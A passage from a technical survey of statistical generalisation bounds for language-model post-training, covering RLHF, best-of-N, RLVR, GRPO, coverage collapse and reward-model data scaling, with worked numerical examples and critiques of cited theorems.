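In the fine-tuning bounds, $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The best-of-N bound has no $n$ because Huang and colleagues take the reward model as given. If the reward model is trained on annotators' comparisons and its error $E$ falls as $1/\sqrt n$, substituting this rate for $E$ shows how the bound depends on the number of comparisons. The table leaves out logarithms and holds everything else fixed.

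| Procedure | What $n$ counts | Rate | Data needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, demonstrator's reward varies | demonstrations | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times |
| Fine-tuning, deterministic demonstrator | demonstrations | $n^{-1}$ | 2 times |
| Best-of-N, balanced $N$ | comparisons | $n^{-1/3}$ | 8 times |
| Best-of-N, bounded $C_\infty$ | comparisons | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times |
| InferenceTimePessimism | comparisons | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times |

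The useful $N$ grows only as $n^{1/3}$, so doubling $N$ takes eight times as many comparisons. With 4,096 features and Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 0.054. Using this value as $E$ in the earlier example lowers the useful $N$ from 85 to about 36.

Developers can also combine the two procedures by fine-tuning a model on responses selected by best-of-N, as Beirami and colleagues note Llama 2's developers did. The best-of-N policy is then the demonstrator, and its loss adds to the imitation error. With 100,000 such responses and a million candidate policies that include the best-of-N policy, the imitation bound is 0.018 for rewards between 0 and 1. In the example where best-of-85 may lose 0.37, generating more demonstrations would therefore reduce the total bound by at most 0.018, while collecting more comparisons could reduce the 0.37.

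## What if training prompts and sampled responses are limited?

Most of the policy bounds so far assume that training exactly maximises its objective, averaged over every possible prompt and response. In practice, a developer has $m$ prompts and samples $k$ responses to each. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores every response, for example by checking a final answer or running code against tests. RLVR needs no comparisons, so $m$ and $k$ are the only sample sizes.

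### Two sources of noise in one average

Take a fixed policy and estimate its average reward from all $mk$ scores. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_p^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{mk},$$

where $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance between prompts in the policy's average reward, and $\sigma_r^2$ is the average variance between responses to the same prompt. With $m=10{,}000$, $k=8$ and both variances equal to 1, the prompt error is 0.01 and the response error is 0.0035, which combine to 0.0106. Sampling ten times as many responses per prompt lowers the total only to 0.0101, while using ten times as many prompts lowers it to 0.0034.

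The two variances can differ a lot. If a policy always solves half the prompts and never solves the others, $\sigma_r$ is zero and a second response to the same prompt adds no information. If it solves each prompt half the time, $\sigma_p$ is zero, and eight responses to one prompt are as informative as one response to each of eight prompts.

For a fixed total of $mk$ responses, no choice of $k$ therefore gives a smaller variance than $k=1$. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* reaches the same conclusion from Hoeffding bounds. It also considers the resources needed to process a new prompt. If these are $c$ times those needed for a response, the bound is smallest at $k=c^{2/3}$ and the variance is smallest at $k=\sqrt c\,\sigma_r/\sigma_p$. The same formulas apply if $c$ includes the work of writing and checking a new problem. At $c=64$, the bound is smallest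 with 16 responses per prompt, and the variance is smallest with 8 if $\sigma_r=\sigma_p$.

### Known rewards and a limited set of prompts

These calculations apply to a policy fixed in advance, but training chooses the policy after seeing the prompts. Li and colleagues analyse this choice in the limit of very large $k$. In their setting of known rewards, the reward is linear in $d$ features and the learner averages exactly over all responses to each training prompt. The KL penalty has weight $\beta=1$. The gradient of the training objective is then

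$$V(\theta)\,(\theta^*-\theta),$$

where $V(\theta)$ is the covariance of the features among the policy's responses to each prompt, averaged over the training prompts. The gradient is zero at the true weights $\theta^*$ for any set of prompts, because the policy with these weights is optimal for each prompt separately. An unlucky sample therefore cannot pull the optimum away from $\theta^*$, but it can leave some directions undetermined.

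If the prompts cover every direction, $V$ is invertible and exact training recovers $\theta^*$ with no error. Li and colleagues prove that this happens with high probability once the number of prompts passes a threshold. For features of length at most 1, this threshold grows at least as fast as $d^3$. With 32 features and true weights of length at most 1, it is about 60 million, although far fewer prompts can make $V$ invertible.

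To handle training prompts that miss some directions, they assume feature coverage, which requires every feature vector to lie within a distance $\epsilon_m$ of the directions in the training data, with $\epsilon_m$ of order $1/m$. This is strict because it applies to every prompt, however rare. Suppose one prompt in a thousand uses a feature that no other prompt uses. A sample of 100 prompts misses it 90% of the time, and the distance is then as large as the feature itself.

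Under this condition, the stability theorem gives a suboptimality of order $1/\sqrt m$, up to a logarithmic factor. The bound's constant contains the inverse of the smallest positive eigenvalue of $V$, although Li and colleagues call the bound dimension-free. If the training prompts cover 4,096 directions and the features and true weights have length at most 1, the bound on the stability parameter is at least 28 at $m=10{,}000$, although the objective never exceeds 9 in absolute value.

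The rate also seems too pessimistic for these assumptions. At the training optimum $\hat\theta$, $V(\hat\theta)(\theta^*-\hat\theta)=0$, so the error in any reward comes only from the uncovered part of its features and is of order $1/m$. The penalised suboptimality is at most half the mean squared reward error, so it is of order $1/m^2$. The proof gets $1/\sqrt m$ because it compares the training objective with the true objective, and their difference depends on how hard the sampled prompts happen to be. This difficulty affects the learned and optimal policies alike, so it largely cancels in a comparison between them. If the paper's simulations do follow $1/\sqrt m$, the simulated features may not meet the coverage condition as strictly as the theorem requires.

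Gradient ascent for $T$ steps adds an error of order $T^{-1/4}$, and stochastic gradient ascent adds one of order $T^{-1/8}$. To reduce this error to order $1/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of prompts, gradient ascent needs on the order of $m^2$ steps and stochastic gradient ascent $m^4$. For 10,000 prompts, that is roughly 100 million and $10^{16}$ steps. More steps never worsen the guarantee, unlike in standard stability results for non-convex training. But the learner here optimises the true reward, so it cannot overoptimise a faulty one.

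### Reward shift and a clipped KL penalty

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* drops the assumption of a known reward. It also covers a clipped KL penalty, which limits each sampled log-ratio $\ell=\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ to between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. For a fixed policy and rewards between 0 and 1, the difference between the measured objective and the true one is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

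$$(1+2\beta\tau)\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2m}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2mk}}\right)+\sqrt{C^\pi}\,E+\beta\,\mathbb E_\pi\big[(|\ell|-\tau)_+\big].$$

The first term is the sampling error. The second is the reward model's root-mean-square error $E$ on its training distribution, magnified by poor coverage. The last is the bias from clipping, where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero.

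At $m=10{,}000$, $k=8$, $\beta=0.1$, $\tau=10$ and $\delta=0.05$, the prompts contribute 0.044 to the sampling error and the responses 0.016. Lowering the threshold $\tau$ reduces both but increases the bias. The sum of sampling error and bias is smallest when the fraction of responses clipped is twice the large bracket, which here means clipping the most extreme 4%. With a million prompts, the fraction falls to 0.4%. If $|\ell|$ exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-t/2}$, the best threshold at 10,000 prompts is 6.4. The sampling error and bias then total 0.054, compared with 0.061 at $\tau=10$ and 0.10 at $\tau=2$. The theorem requires a threshold chosen in advance, so choosing it from the same responses is only a heuristic.

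The coverage coefficient $C^\pi$ in this bound compares prompts as well as responses. Suppose half of users' prompts are about coding, but only 5% of the prompts in the preference data are. This mismatch alone multiplies the bound on the reward error by

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5^2}{0.05}+\frac{0.5^2}{0.95}}\approx2.3 .$$

If the policy's responses have a coverage coefficient of 4 and $E$ is 0.02, the reward term is about 0.09, which is more than the other terms combined. More preference labels, especially on coding prompts, would reduce this term, but more training prompts or sampled responses would not. The paper does not derive an error rate in terms of the number of labels, and its main text reports no experiments.

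For policies chosen after seeing the data, the paper uses a PAC-Bayes bound. The developer fixes a prior distribution over policies in advance, and the bound grows with the KL divergence between the distribution that training produces and this prior. Choosing among 100 checkpoints fixed in advance adds at most $\log100$ under the square root, which raises the prompt error from 0.044 to about 0.066. But for ordinary training of all the weights, the divergence can grow with the number of parameters. If each of a billion parameters added 0.001, the total would be a million. Since $\sqrt{10^6/20{,}000}$ is about 7 and rewards never exceed 1, the bound would be useless.

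### A bound for real models

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, avoid this problem by making the trained change to the model very small. If a file of $b$ bits can store the change, there are at most $2^b$ possible changes of that size, and a union bound over them costs $b\log2$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true accuracy is at least the measured accuracy minus

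$$\left(1+\frac1{\sqrt k}\right)\sqrt{\frac{b\log 2+2\log b+\log(2/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

The term $2\log b$ is the price of not fixing the file size in advance.

A union bound requires the same data for every candidate model, but each model generates its own responses. Zhu and colleagues therefore generate text with the Gumbel-max trick, which adds random noise to the model's score for every possible token and picks the token with the highest total. This gives the usual sampling probabilities but makes the response a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the model, so the noise can serve as data that all candidates share.

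They start from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and compress the result of training in three steps:

- They train a teacher with reinforcement learning, using LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen model.
- A student with far fewer trainable numbers learns to match the teacher's token probabilities on the student's own responses. The student uses TinyLoRA, which builds each update from a short trainable vector and fixed random matrices.
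- They round the student's trained numbers to five possible values, or about 2.3 bits each.

The bound depends only on the final student, so the teacher's size does not increase it. After compression, the student's change is on average 14,796 times smaller than the teacher's, and the student keeps 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy.

Suppose the student's change takes 6,000 bits, or 750 bytes. The maths dataset has 456,285 prompts, so the prompt penalty is 0.068 at $\delta=0.05$. With 64 responses per prompt, the response penalty adds 0.008. Measuring accuracy on only 4,096 of the training prompts adds another 0.022, bringing the total penalty in the bound to just under 0.10. If the change took 14,796 times as many bits, the prompt penalty alone would be about 8.

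Zhu and colleagues obtained useful bounds in all four domains they tested: mathematics, programming, general knowledge and translating questions into database queries. The guaranteed accuracy is 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. The database task has the smallest total penalty, partly because it has 2.5 million prompts. Training the small student with reinforcement learning, without a teacher, lowered the guarantee by 15% on average. Some of the gain over the base model may reflect formatting, since in at least two domains an answer counts only if it is in the required format.

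The developer could remove the response penalty, which is already small, by sampling the 64 responses after training has finished. The chosen model would then not depend on the randomness of the responses, so the 0.022 for measuring accuracy on a random subset would cover this noise too, and the Gumbel-max trick would be unnecessary.

A held-out test set gives a tighter guarantee than the compression bound. With 4,096 unused prompts, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that measured accuracy is within about 2 points of true accuracy, without any compression. The compression bound is useful when a developer wants to train on every prompt, and it shows that a very small change to a model can produce a large improvement that generalises. It covers only prompts from the training distribution, and nobody has shown that much larger models can be compressed this far without losing accuracy.

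### What a group of responses adds to training

Sampling more responses per prompt does little to improve these bounds, but it can matter during training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for RLVR, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards (*On the optimization dynamics of RLVR*, 2025). If all the rewards are equal, the prompt contributes nothing to the update. When a policy solves a problem 1% of the time, every response is wrong in 92% of groups of eight and 53% of groups of 64.

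The group mean stands in for the policy's true average reward on the prompt, which older algorithms estimate with a second network. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of $\log\pi(y_i\mid x)$. Without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO's gradient estimate for one prompt is

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k g_i\,(r_i-\bar r)=\frac{k-1}{k}\times\text{average over pairs of }\;\tfrac12(g_i-g_j)(r_i-r_j).$$

*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO using the theory of U-statistics, in this case averages over all pairs in a sample. The expected value of the pair average is the true gradient, so subtracting the group mean only shrinks the expected update, to $7/8$ of the true gradient for a group of $k=8$ responses. Part of the random error would remain even if the algorithm knew the true average reward, and its variance is of order $1/k$. Estimating that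 average adds an error whose variance is only of order $1/k^2$.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that GRPO asymptotically performs as well as an algorithm that knows the true average, and is asymptotically optimal within a broad class of policy gradient methods. They also derive finite-sample bounds on the gradient error and the suboptimality. In their theory, the best group size depends on the training data and model architecture but not on the number of training steps, and their experiments support this.

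Zhou and colleagues cite a proof by Davis and Recht that dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO maximise an arcsine transformation of the expected reward. In large groups, a prompt with a 1% success rate receives about five times the weight of one with a 50% success rate. If the policy class is limited, the best policy for this objective may not have the highest average accuracy.

*Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) proves that, for the version without the division, the average squared gradient falls as $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ training steps. This rate does not depend on a fixed number of prompts, and a small gradient does not guarantee a good policy.

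### Coverage collapse

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, show how training can stall at a poor policy. They study REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method behind GRPO, which adjusts the weights in the direction that raises average reward fastest. If every response $y$ has its own weight, the gradient for that weight is

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-J\big),$$

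where $J$ is the policy's average reward. A common response with a good reward can therefore gain faster than a rarer one with the best reward.

For example, response A has reward 1 and probability 0.2, and response B has reward 0.9 and probability 0.5. The remaining probability is spread over thousands of responses with reward 0. The average reward is 0.65, so the gradients for A and B are 0.07 and 0.125. One step with learning rate 0.2 raises the average reward to 0.654 but lowers A's probability to 0.1997, because B's gradient is larger than A's. Over several hundred steps, A's probability falls to about 0.06 before it recovers, even though the average reward rises throughout.

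Huang and colleagues measure coverage by $C$, the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of giving a best response. $C$ rises from 5 to about 16 in this example, but they construct a problem in which it starts at no more than 6 and grows to $e^{\Theta(1/\sqrt\epsilon)}$ before REINFORCE gets within $\epsilon$ of the best reward and stays there. If the constant hidden by $\Theta$ is 1, this is about 22,000 at $\epsilon=0.01$ and 490 million at $\epsilon=0.0025$. The number of steps required grows at least in proportion to $C/\sqrt\epsilon$.

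This happens even with exact gradients, so neither more prompts nor more responses per prompt would prevent it. A KL penalty towards the initial model does not prevent it either, because its weight must be of order $\epsilon$ to allow a nearly optimal policy, and a penalty that weak acts only after coverage has collapsed. Best-of-N sampling from the initial model would find a best response within a few draws.

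### Why reference resets need $1/\epsilon^3$ samples

As a remedy, Huang and colleagues analyse replacing the reference policy with the current policy after each round of training, as REBEL does. The penalty can then stay strong, because each round only has to make a small improvement. Since $t$ exact rounds have the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $t$, the shortfall in plain reward would be at most $\beta\log C/t$, with $C$ measured for the initial model. With a fixed $\beta$, reaching an error of $\epsilon$ therefore takes about $1/\epsilon$ rounds.

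Each round also has to be accurate, because errors accumulate. Let $p$ be the probability of giving a best response to a prompt. An exact update never lowers $p$. If the actual policy differs from the exact one by a KL divergence of $\nu$, the update can lower $\sqrt p$ by at most $\sqrt\nu$, since the squared Hellinger distance is at most the KL divergence. Over $T$ rounds, $\sqrt p$ can fall by up to $T\sqrt\nu$. To keep this drop well below the initial value of $\sqrt p$, which is $1/\sqrt C$, $\nu$ has to be of order $1/(CT^2)$, or $\epsilon^2/C$ when $T$ is about $1/\epsilon$.

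Within a round, the strong KL penalty gives the fast rate, so a divergence of $\nu$ takes about $d/\nu$ samples. The total is

$$\underbrace{\frac1\epsilon}_{\text{rounds}}\times\underbrace{\frac{Cd}{\epsilon^2}}_{\text{samples per round}}=\frac{Cd}{\epsilon^3},$$

up to logarithms and a factor for the size of the reward. Reducing the error tenfold thus takes 1,000 times as many samples, compared with 100 times at the usual rate. For $C=10$, $\beta=1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the theorem uses 300 rounds and requires a KL divergence below $3\times10^{-9}$ in each. It has to allow for errors that all push the policy in the same direction, so in practice much less accuracy may be enough.

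Huang and colleagues prove such guarantees for several algorithms. PPO is the clipped policy gradient method that GRPO builds on. The two Kimi losses resemble those used to train the Kimi models, and they fit the policy's log-ratios to rewards minus an estimated baseline. The table omits logarithms and all factors other than $\epsilon$.

| Algorithm with resets | Rounds | Prompts $m$ | Responses per prompt $k$ |
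|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without clipping | $1/\epsilon$ | $1/\epsilon^3$ | 1 |
| REBEL, both responses from the current policy | $1/\epsilon$ | $1/\epsilon^3$ | 2 |
| Kimi loss, mean reward as baseline | $1/\epsilon^{1.5}$ | $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ | 2 |
| Kimi loss, estimated normaliser as baseline | $1/\epsilon$ | $1/\epsilon^3$ | $1/\epsilon$ |

The mean reward is a biased baseline, and controlling the bias requires a stronger penalty and therefore more rounds. Using the normaliser avoids this bias, but estimating the normaliser accurately requires many responses to each prompt.

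These theorems assume new prompts in every round, so they do not cover repeated training on the same $m$ prompts. They also assume exact rewards that are linear in the same features as the policy. In a small simulation with exact gradients, resetting the reference every 100 steps avoided the long plateau that REINFORCE reached. Developers of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 also reset the reference. But according to Huang and colleagues, it is common to take only one to four gradient steps on each batch, which may leave each round far from the accuracy that the theory requires.

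## How can bounds for different procedures be compared fairly?

The bounds for post-training procedures fall at rates from $1/n$ to $n^{-1/3}$, but the rate alone is a poor guide to which procedure works better. The bounds concern different quantities, count different data and rest on different assumptions. A fair comparison takes five steps:

1. Convert both bounds to the same quantity, such as suboptimality in plain reward.
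2. Convert $n$ to the same unit, such as hours of annotation. If a demonstration takes ten minutes to write and a comparison takes two minutes to make, 10,000 demonstrations cost as much as 50,000 comparisons.
3. Put both bounds under the same assumptions. If one theorem hides the coverage coefficient in a constant and the other writes it out, use the same value in both.
4. Restore the constants and logarithms, insert the actual $n$, and check that the result is below the largest error possible.
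5. Look for a lower bound on the error of the procedure that has the larger upper bound.

### When $1/n$ guarantees less than $1/\sqrt n$

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Method A's penalised suboptimality is at most $100/(\beta n)$, and method B's suboptimality in plain reward is at most $\sqrt{100/n}$. With $n=100{,}000$ and $\beta=0.1$, the bounds are 0.01 and 0.032, so A seems about three times better.

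Converting A's bound to plain reward adds a term for the KL penalty, which can be as large as 0.69 if the best response has reference probability 0.001. A's bound then becomes 0.70, which is 22 times B's. B's bound has no similar conversion in the other direction, because a policy with a high plain reward may be very far from the reference policy.

Rates in training steps cause a similar confusion, because they don't describe how many comparisons a developer needs. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that DPO converges quadratically with two ways of choosing responses and linearly with uniform sampling. Linear convergence means that each step shrinks the error by a constant factor, while quadratic convergence roughly squares it. Starting from an error of 0.1, halving the error at each step takes 24 steps to reach $10^{-8}$, and squaring it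 takes three.

### Why two upper bounds cannot rank two methods

An upper bound can be far above the actual error, so the method with the larger bound may still be better. For example, DPO and RLHF return the same policy in the linear setting with shared features, yet the data terms in their published bounds are smaller for RLHF at 100,000 comparisons and smaller for DPO at a million.

Showing that one method is better requires an upper bound on its error that lies below a lower bound for the other method, as RLHF's does in the example with sparse rewards and 10,000 comparisons. A minimax lower bound applies to every method, so it cannot separate two methods that both reach it. Even a proven ranking may hold only in the worst case, and the lower-ranked method can still do better on a particular dataset.

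The table omits logarithmic factors in $n$, and $m$ is the number of prompts. In the last column, "in $n$" means that a lower bound matches the power of $n$ but not all of the other factors.

| Procedure | Quantity bounded | Rate with size term | Coverage condition | $R$ and $\beta$ | Matching lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear reward model | error of reward gaps in the data | $\sqrt{d/n}$ | none | $e^R$ | yes, for fixed $R$ |
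| Pessimistic RLHF, linear reward | plain suboptimality | $\sqrt{d/n}$ | best policy | $e^R$ | yes, for fixed $R$ |
| χPO | plain suboptimality | $\sqrt{\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n}$ | one good policy | $e^{2R}$, tuned $\beta$ | in $n$ |
| DPO, log-linear policy | plain suboptimality, minus the cost of the KL penalty | $d/(\beta n)$ | all feature directions | $1/\beta$ | claimed, but in doubt |
| RLHF with two rounds of data | penalised suboptimality | $\log N/(\beta n)$ | reference policy, first round only | $e^R/\beta$ | in $n$, $N$ and $\beta$ |
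| Greedy sampling | penalised suboptimality | $\log N/n$ | data from the reference policy | $e^{2/\beta}/\beta$ | in $n$ and $N$ |
| XPO, online | penalised suboptimality | $\sqrt{\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n}$ | coverability | $e^{2R}$ | in $n$, for small $\beta$ |
| SE-POPO, online | plain suboptimality | $\sqrt{d\log\lvert\mathcal R\rvert/n}$ | best policy has bounded KL | $R^{3.5}$, small $\beta$ | in $n$ |
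| Fine-tuning, deterministic demonstrator | shortfall from demonstrator | $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | none | $R$ | yes |
| Fine-tuning, varying reward | shortfall from demonstrator | $\sqrt{\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n}$ | none | $R$ | yes |
| Best-of-N, balanced $N$ | loss against a comparison policy | $(d/n)^{1/3}$ | comparison policy | through reward error | for best-of-N itself |
| PPO with reference resets | plain suboptimality | $(Cd/m)^{1/3}$ | initial policy gives a best response | size of the reward | no |
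| RLVR with a $b$-bit update | measured minus true accuracy | $\sqrt{b/m}$ | none | none | no |

Fine-tuning on a deterministic demonstrator has one of the fastest rates in the table, but its bound is on the shortfall from the demonstrator. If the demonstrator's reward is 0.1 below the best possible, the bound on the fine-tuned model's shortfall from the best policy stays above 0.1 at any $n$. The bound for pessimistic RLHF, with $d=4{,}096$ and all other factors equal to 1, falls below 0.1 at about 410,000 comparisons. The better guarantee therefore depends on the demonstrator's quality and the costs of demonstrations and comparisons.

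### An instance with 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons

For the linear reward model, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 0.20, and the full bound is $(C/\gamma)\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/n}$. The value of $C$ follows from the proof. Each label has variance at most $1/4$, so the gradient of the loss at the true weights has norm at most about $\frac12\sqrt{d/n}$. The curvature step then doubles this, so $C$ is about 1, and at $\delta=0.05$ the bound is about $0.21/\gamma$.

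The table compares this bound with the error expected in large samples if every gap in the data equals $R$. The last column gives the largest possible error of a model that learns nothing and predicts a tie for every pair.

| $R$ | $1/\gamma$ | Guaranteed error | Large-sample error | Predicting ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 1.06 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 4 | 57 | 11.8 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 4,600 | not valid | 10 |

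At $R=10$, the slope of the logistic curve can be as small as 0.000045. If every pair had a reward gap of 10, the worse response would win only four or five of the 100,000 comparisons, far too few to estimate 4,096 weights. Guaranteeing an error below 10 would take about 21 billion comparisons. Real preference data contain many closer pairs, so the actual error should be much smaller. Even at $R=1$, the guaranteed error is slightly larger than the error from predicting ties.

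Such a bound still describes how the error scales. Quadrupling $n$ halves the bound at any $R$, and twice as many features require twice as many comparisons to keep the bound the same. For a fixed $R$, the lower bound depends on $d$ and $n$ in the same way, so this scaling is not just a product of the proof. A developer can therefore estimate the unknown constant by training on several subsets of the data, then use the rate to extrapolate.

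Bounding log loss instead of reward error removes most of the problem with $R$. In large samples, a correctly specified model fitted by maximum likelihood has an expected excess log loss of about $d/(2n)$, which does not depend on $R$ and is 0.02 here. By the calibration inequality of Wills and colleagues, the model's accuracy is then at most about 0.20 below that of the true reward. The $d/(2n)$ approximation fails at $R=10$ with so few upsets, but it is reasonable when most gaps are moderate.

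### What happens when developers add comparisons

Early measurements found steady gains in accuracy. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons and gained about 1.1 percentage points of validation accuracy with each doubling. In *WebGPT* (2021), the gain was about 1.8 points. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) fitted a formula for helpfulness data,

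$$\text{accuracy}\approx0.72+0.007\log\frac{P}{10^{11}}+0.015\log\frac{n}{80{,}000},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters. With natural logarithms, a doubling of $n$ adds 1.0 point. The results on a second dataset looked quite different and did not suggest a simple formula.

A logarithmic fit over three doublings of the data is compatible with a $1/\sqrt n$ error, because the two curves are hard to tell apart over that range. If the shortfall in accuracy falls as $1/\sqrt n$, each doubling gains 0.71 times as much as the previous one. Gains of 1.5, 1.1 and 0.7 points would match the average of a logarithmic curve that gains 1.1 points per doubling. The two curves would never differ by more than about 0.4 points, which is less than the standard error on a test set of 10,000 pairs. Their forecasts for larger datasets differ far more, because the $1/\sqrt n$ curve can gain only another 1.8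 points, however much data the developer adds.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, covered a wider range and measured the aligned model's reward instead of accuracy. They first derive a law from a simple model in which every possible response has an independent Gaussian reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. A random fraction $p$ of the responses is relevant to any given prompt. The most reward that a policy can gain over the base policy is then

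$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pn)\}},$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence from the base policy. The second term follows from counting. At most $2n$ responses appear in $n$ comparisons, so about $2pn$ of them are relevant to a prompt, and the best of $k$ Gaussian rewards is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log k}$ above average. The policy knows nothing about the other responses.

Comparing all pairs among about $\sqrt{2n}$ responses gives a gain of the same order, even when the labels have Bradley-Terry noise. The law also implies the KL budget should grow as $\log(pn)$. With $\sigma=1$ and $p=0.01$, the data term rises from 3.9 at 100,000 comparisons to 4.5 at a million.

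This law is consistent with a suboptimality of order $1/\sqrt n$, because it concerns a different quantity and makes a different assumption about generalisation. With linear features, every comparison improves the estimates for all responses, and the policy approaches a fixed best value. When rewards are independent, a comparison improves only the estimates for the responses compared, and there is always a better response to find.

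Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and had it label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They trained smaller Qwen3 models on these labels and selected responses by best-of-$N$, using the $N$ at which the true reward peaked. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, $\sqrt{\log n}$ fitted the peak gain with an $R^2$ of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for $\log n$, 0.803 for $\sqrt n$ and 0.571 for $n$. Without label noise, $\sqrt{\log n}$ fitted clearly better than $\log n$ only for the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

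All four of these curves grow without limit, so the comparison does not test whether a curve that levels off would fit. If the gains followed $\sqrt{\log n}$ exactly, at ten sizes spaced as in the experiment, fitting $a-b/\sqrt n$ would give an $R^2$ of about 0.89, but fitting $a-bn^{-0.1}$ would give more than 0.99. The measurements are therefore evidence against a plain $1/\sqrt n$ approach to a limit, but not against a much slower one. Every prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset contained only two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the improvement probably came from the variety of prompts, which the number of comparisons does not measure.

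In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs from votes on the StackExchange forums. On tests with deliberately flawed responses, the log loss fell as a power of the number of pairs at every model size. On tests with verifiable answers, the largest model improved consistently and the smallest did not improve. On tests of subjective preference, more data did not help and sometimes increased the loss. During training of the 72-billion-parameter model, the loss dropped suddenly at about 12.6 million pairs, which no smooth rate would predict.

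The subjective results do not contradict the theory, which assumes that test comparisons come from the same source as the training data. A reward model can approach the preferences of forum voters without approaching those of another group. Wang and colleagues found that more training reduced the model's preference for long, heavily formatted responses, while some of the subjective tests rewarded that style.

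Other studies found almost no effect of additional data:

- In *CDRRM* (2026), a judge model that scores responses against written criteria improved between 1,000 and 3,000 training examples and then stayed level up to 20,000.
- In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025), DPO satisfied 80.6% of constraints after training on 5,000 pairs, 80.9% on 15,000 and 80.3% on 20,000.
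- In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), adding prompts to an initial set of a million did not improve RLHF.

In the DPO experiment, quadrupling the number of pairs should have halved an estimation error of order $1/\sqrt n$, so that error was probably a small part of the remaining shortfall. The larger datasets also came from sampling more responses, apparently to the same prompts. Another possible cause of the shortfall is the misspecification that Gopalan and colleagues describe, which persists even with unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation.

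The result for prompts fits the bounds. At a million prompts, the sampling error of a fixed policy's average reward is already about 0.001 on a scale of 0 to 1. About 90% of the new prompts also had reward scores above 0.5, which left less to learn from them. The researchers then selected low-scoring prompts for training instead.

Preference comparisons from different sources can differ greatly in value. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million pairs and kept 26 million after checks by people and language models. Their 0.6-billion-parameter reward model averaged 70.9% over seven benchmarks, close to the 71.6% of an earlier 70-billion-parameter model. They attribute their results to both the quality and the quantity of the pairs. Neither a larger $n$ nor a better rate captures differences in quality.

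### A scaling law for DPO and diverse values

Im and Li (2024), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, ask how much data DPO needs when the comparisons concern many different values, such as risk aversion or openness. They assume $K$ values, each with one cluster of statements that agree with it and another of statements that disagree. A language model's internal representations of the statements form Gaussian clusters, and different values vary in orthogonal directions. DPO trains only the last layer and learns whether to endorse each statement with a one-token response.

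They follow the implicit reward gap of every training pair during training, which lets them bound the error of a model that stops early. With $Q$ training examples per cluster, the share of new comparisons that the model gets wrong is at most

$$2KQ^2e^{-Q/45}.$$

To keep this bound below 0.05, $Q$ must be about 880 at $K=10$, 1,000 at $K=100$ and 1,110 at $K=1{,}000$. The number of examples per cluster grows only as $\log K$, while the total, $2KQ$, rises from about 18,000 to 2.2 million. Im and Li say that ten values require more than 875 samples per value, but by their definition of $Q$ this is the number per cluster, so the number per value is twice as large.

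The error falls exponentially because the clusters are far apart and the labels contain no noise, much as a clear margin between two responses speeds up learning. But the theorem requires the clusters to become tighter as $Q$ grows, so the formula does not describe how the error falls on a fixed problem as data increases. The theorem allows a mean squared distance from a cluster's centre of at most about 0.005. Im and Li measured 0.227 in Llama embeddings of real statements, about 46 times as much.

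The confidence level is another weakness. The simplified theorem allows a failure probability of up to

$$8KQ^{9/4}\,\max\big\{e^{-c\sqrt Q/5},\;e^{-Q^{3/4}/256}\big\},$$

where Im and Li leave the constant $c$ unspecified. At $K=10$ and $Q=875$, this expression is above 100 million, so the theorem guarantees nothing. It cannot fall below 1 until there are about 160,000 examples per cluster. A more detailed version in the appendix can do much better if different values share few response tokens.

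Im and Li trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on statements that express up to 16 personality traits and views. As the number of values $K$ rose from one to eight, test error rose from 0% to 18.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 0% to 5.6% for Mistral-7B. A linear fit in $K$ had an $R^2$ of at least 0.95 for each of the three models. This is consistent with the factor $K$ in the bound, but Im and Li did not vary the amount of data per value, so they did not test the $\log K$ requirement. The average reward gap on Qwen's training pairs also fell from 0.65 to 0.23, so slower optimisation may explain part of the rise in test error.

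### Noisy labels hide the rate

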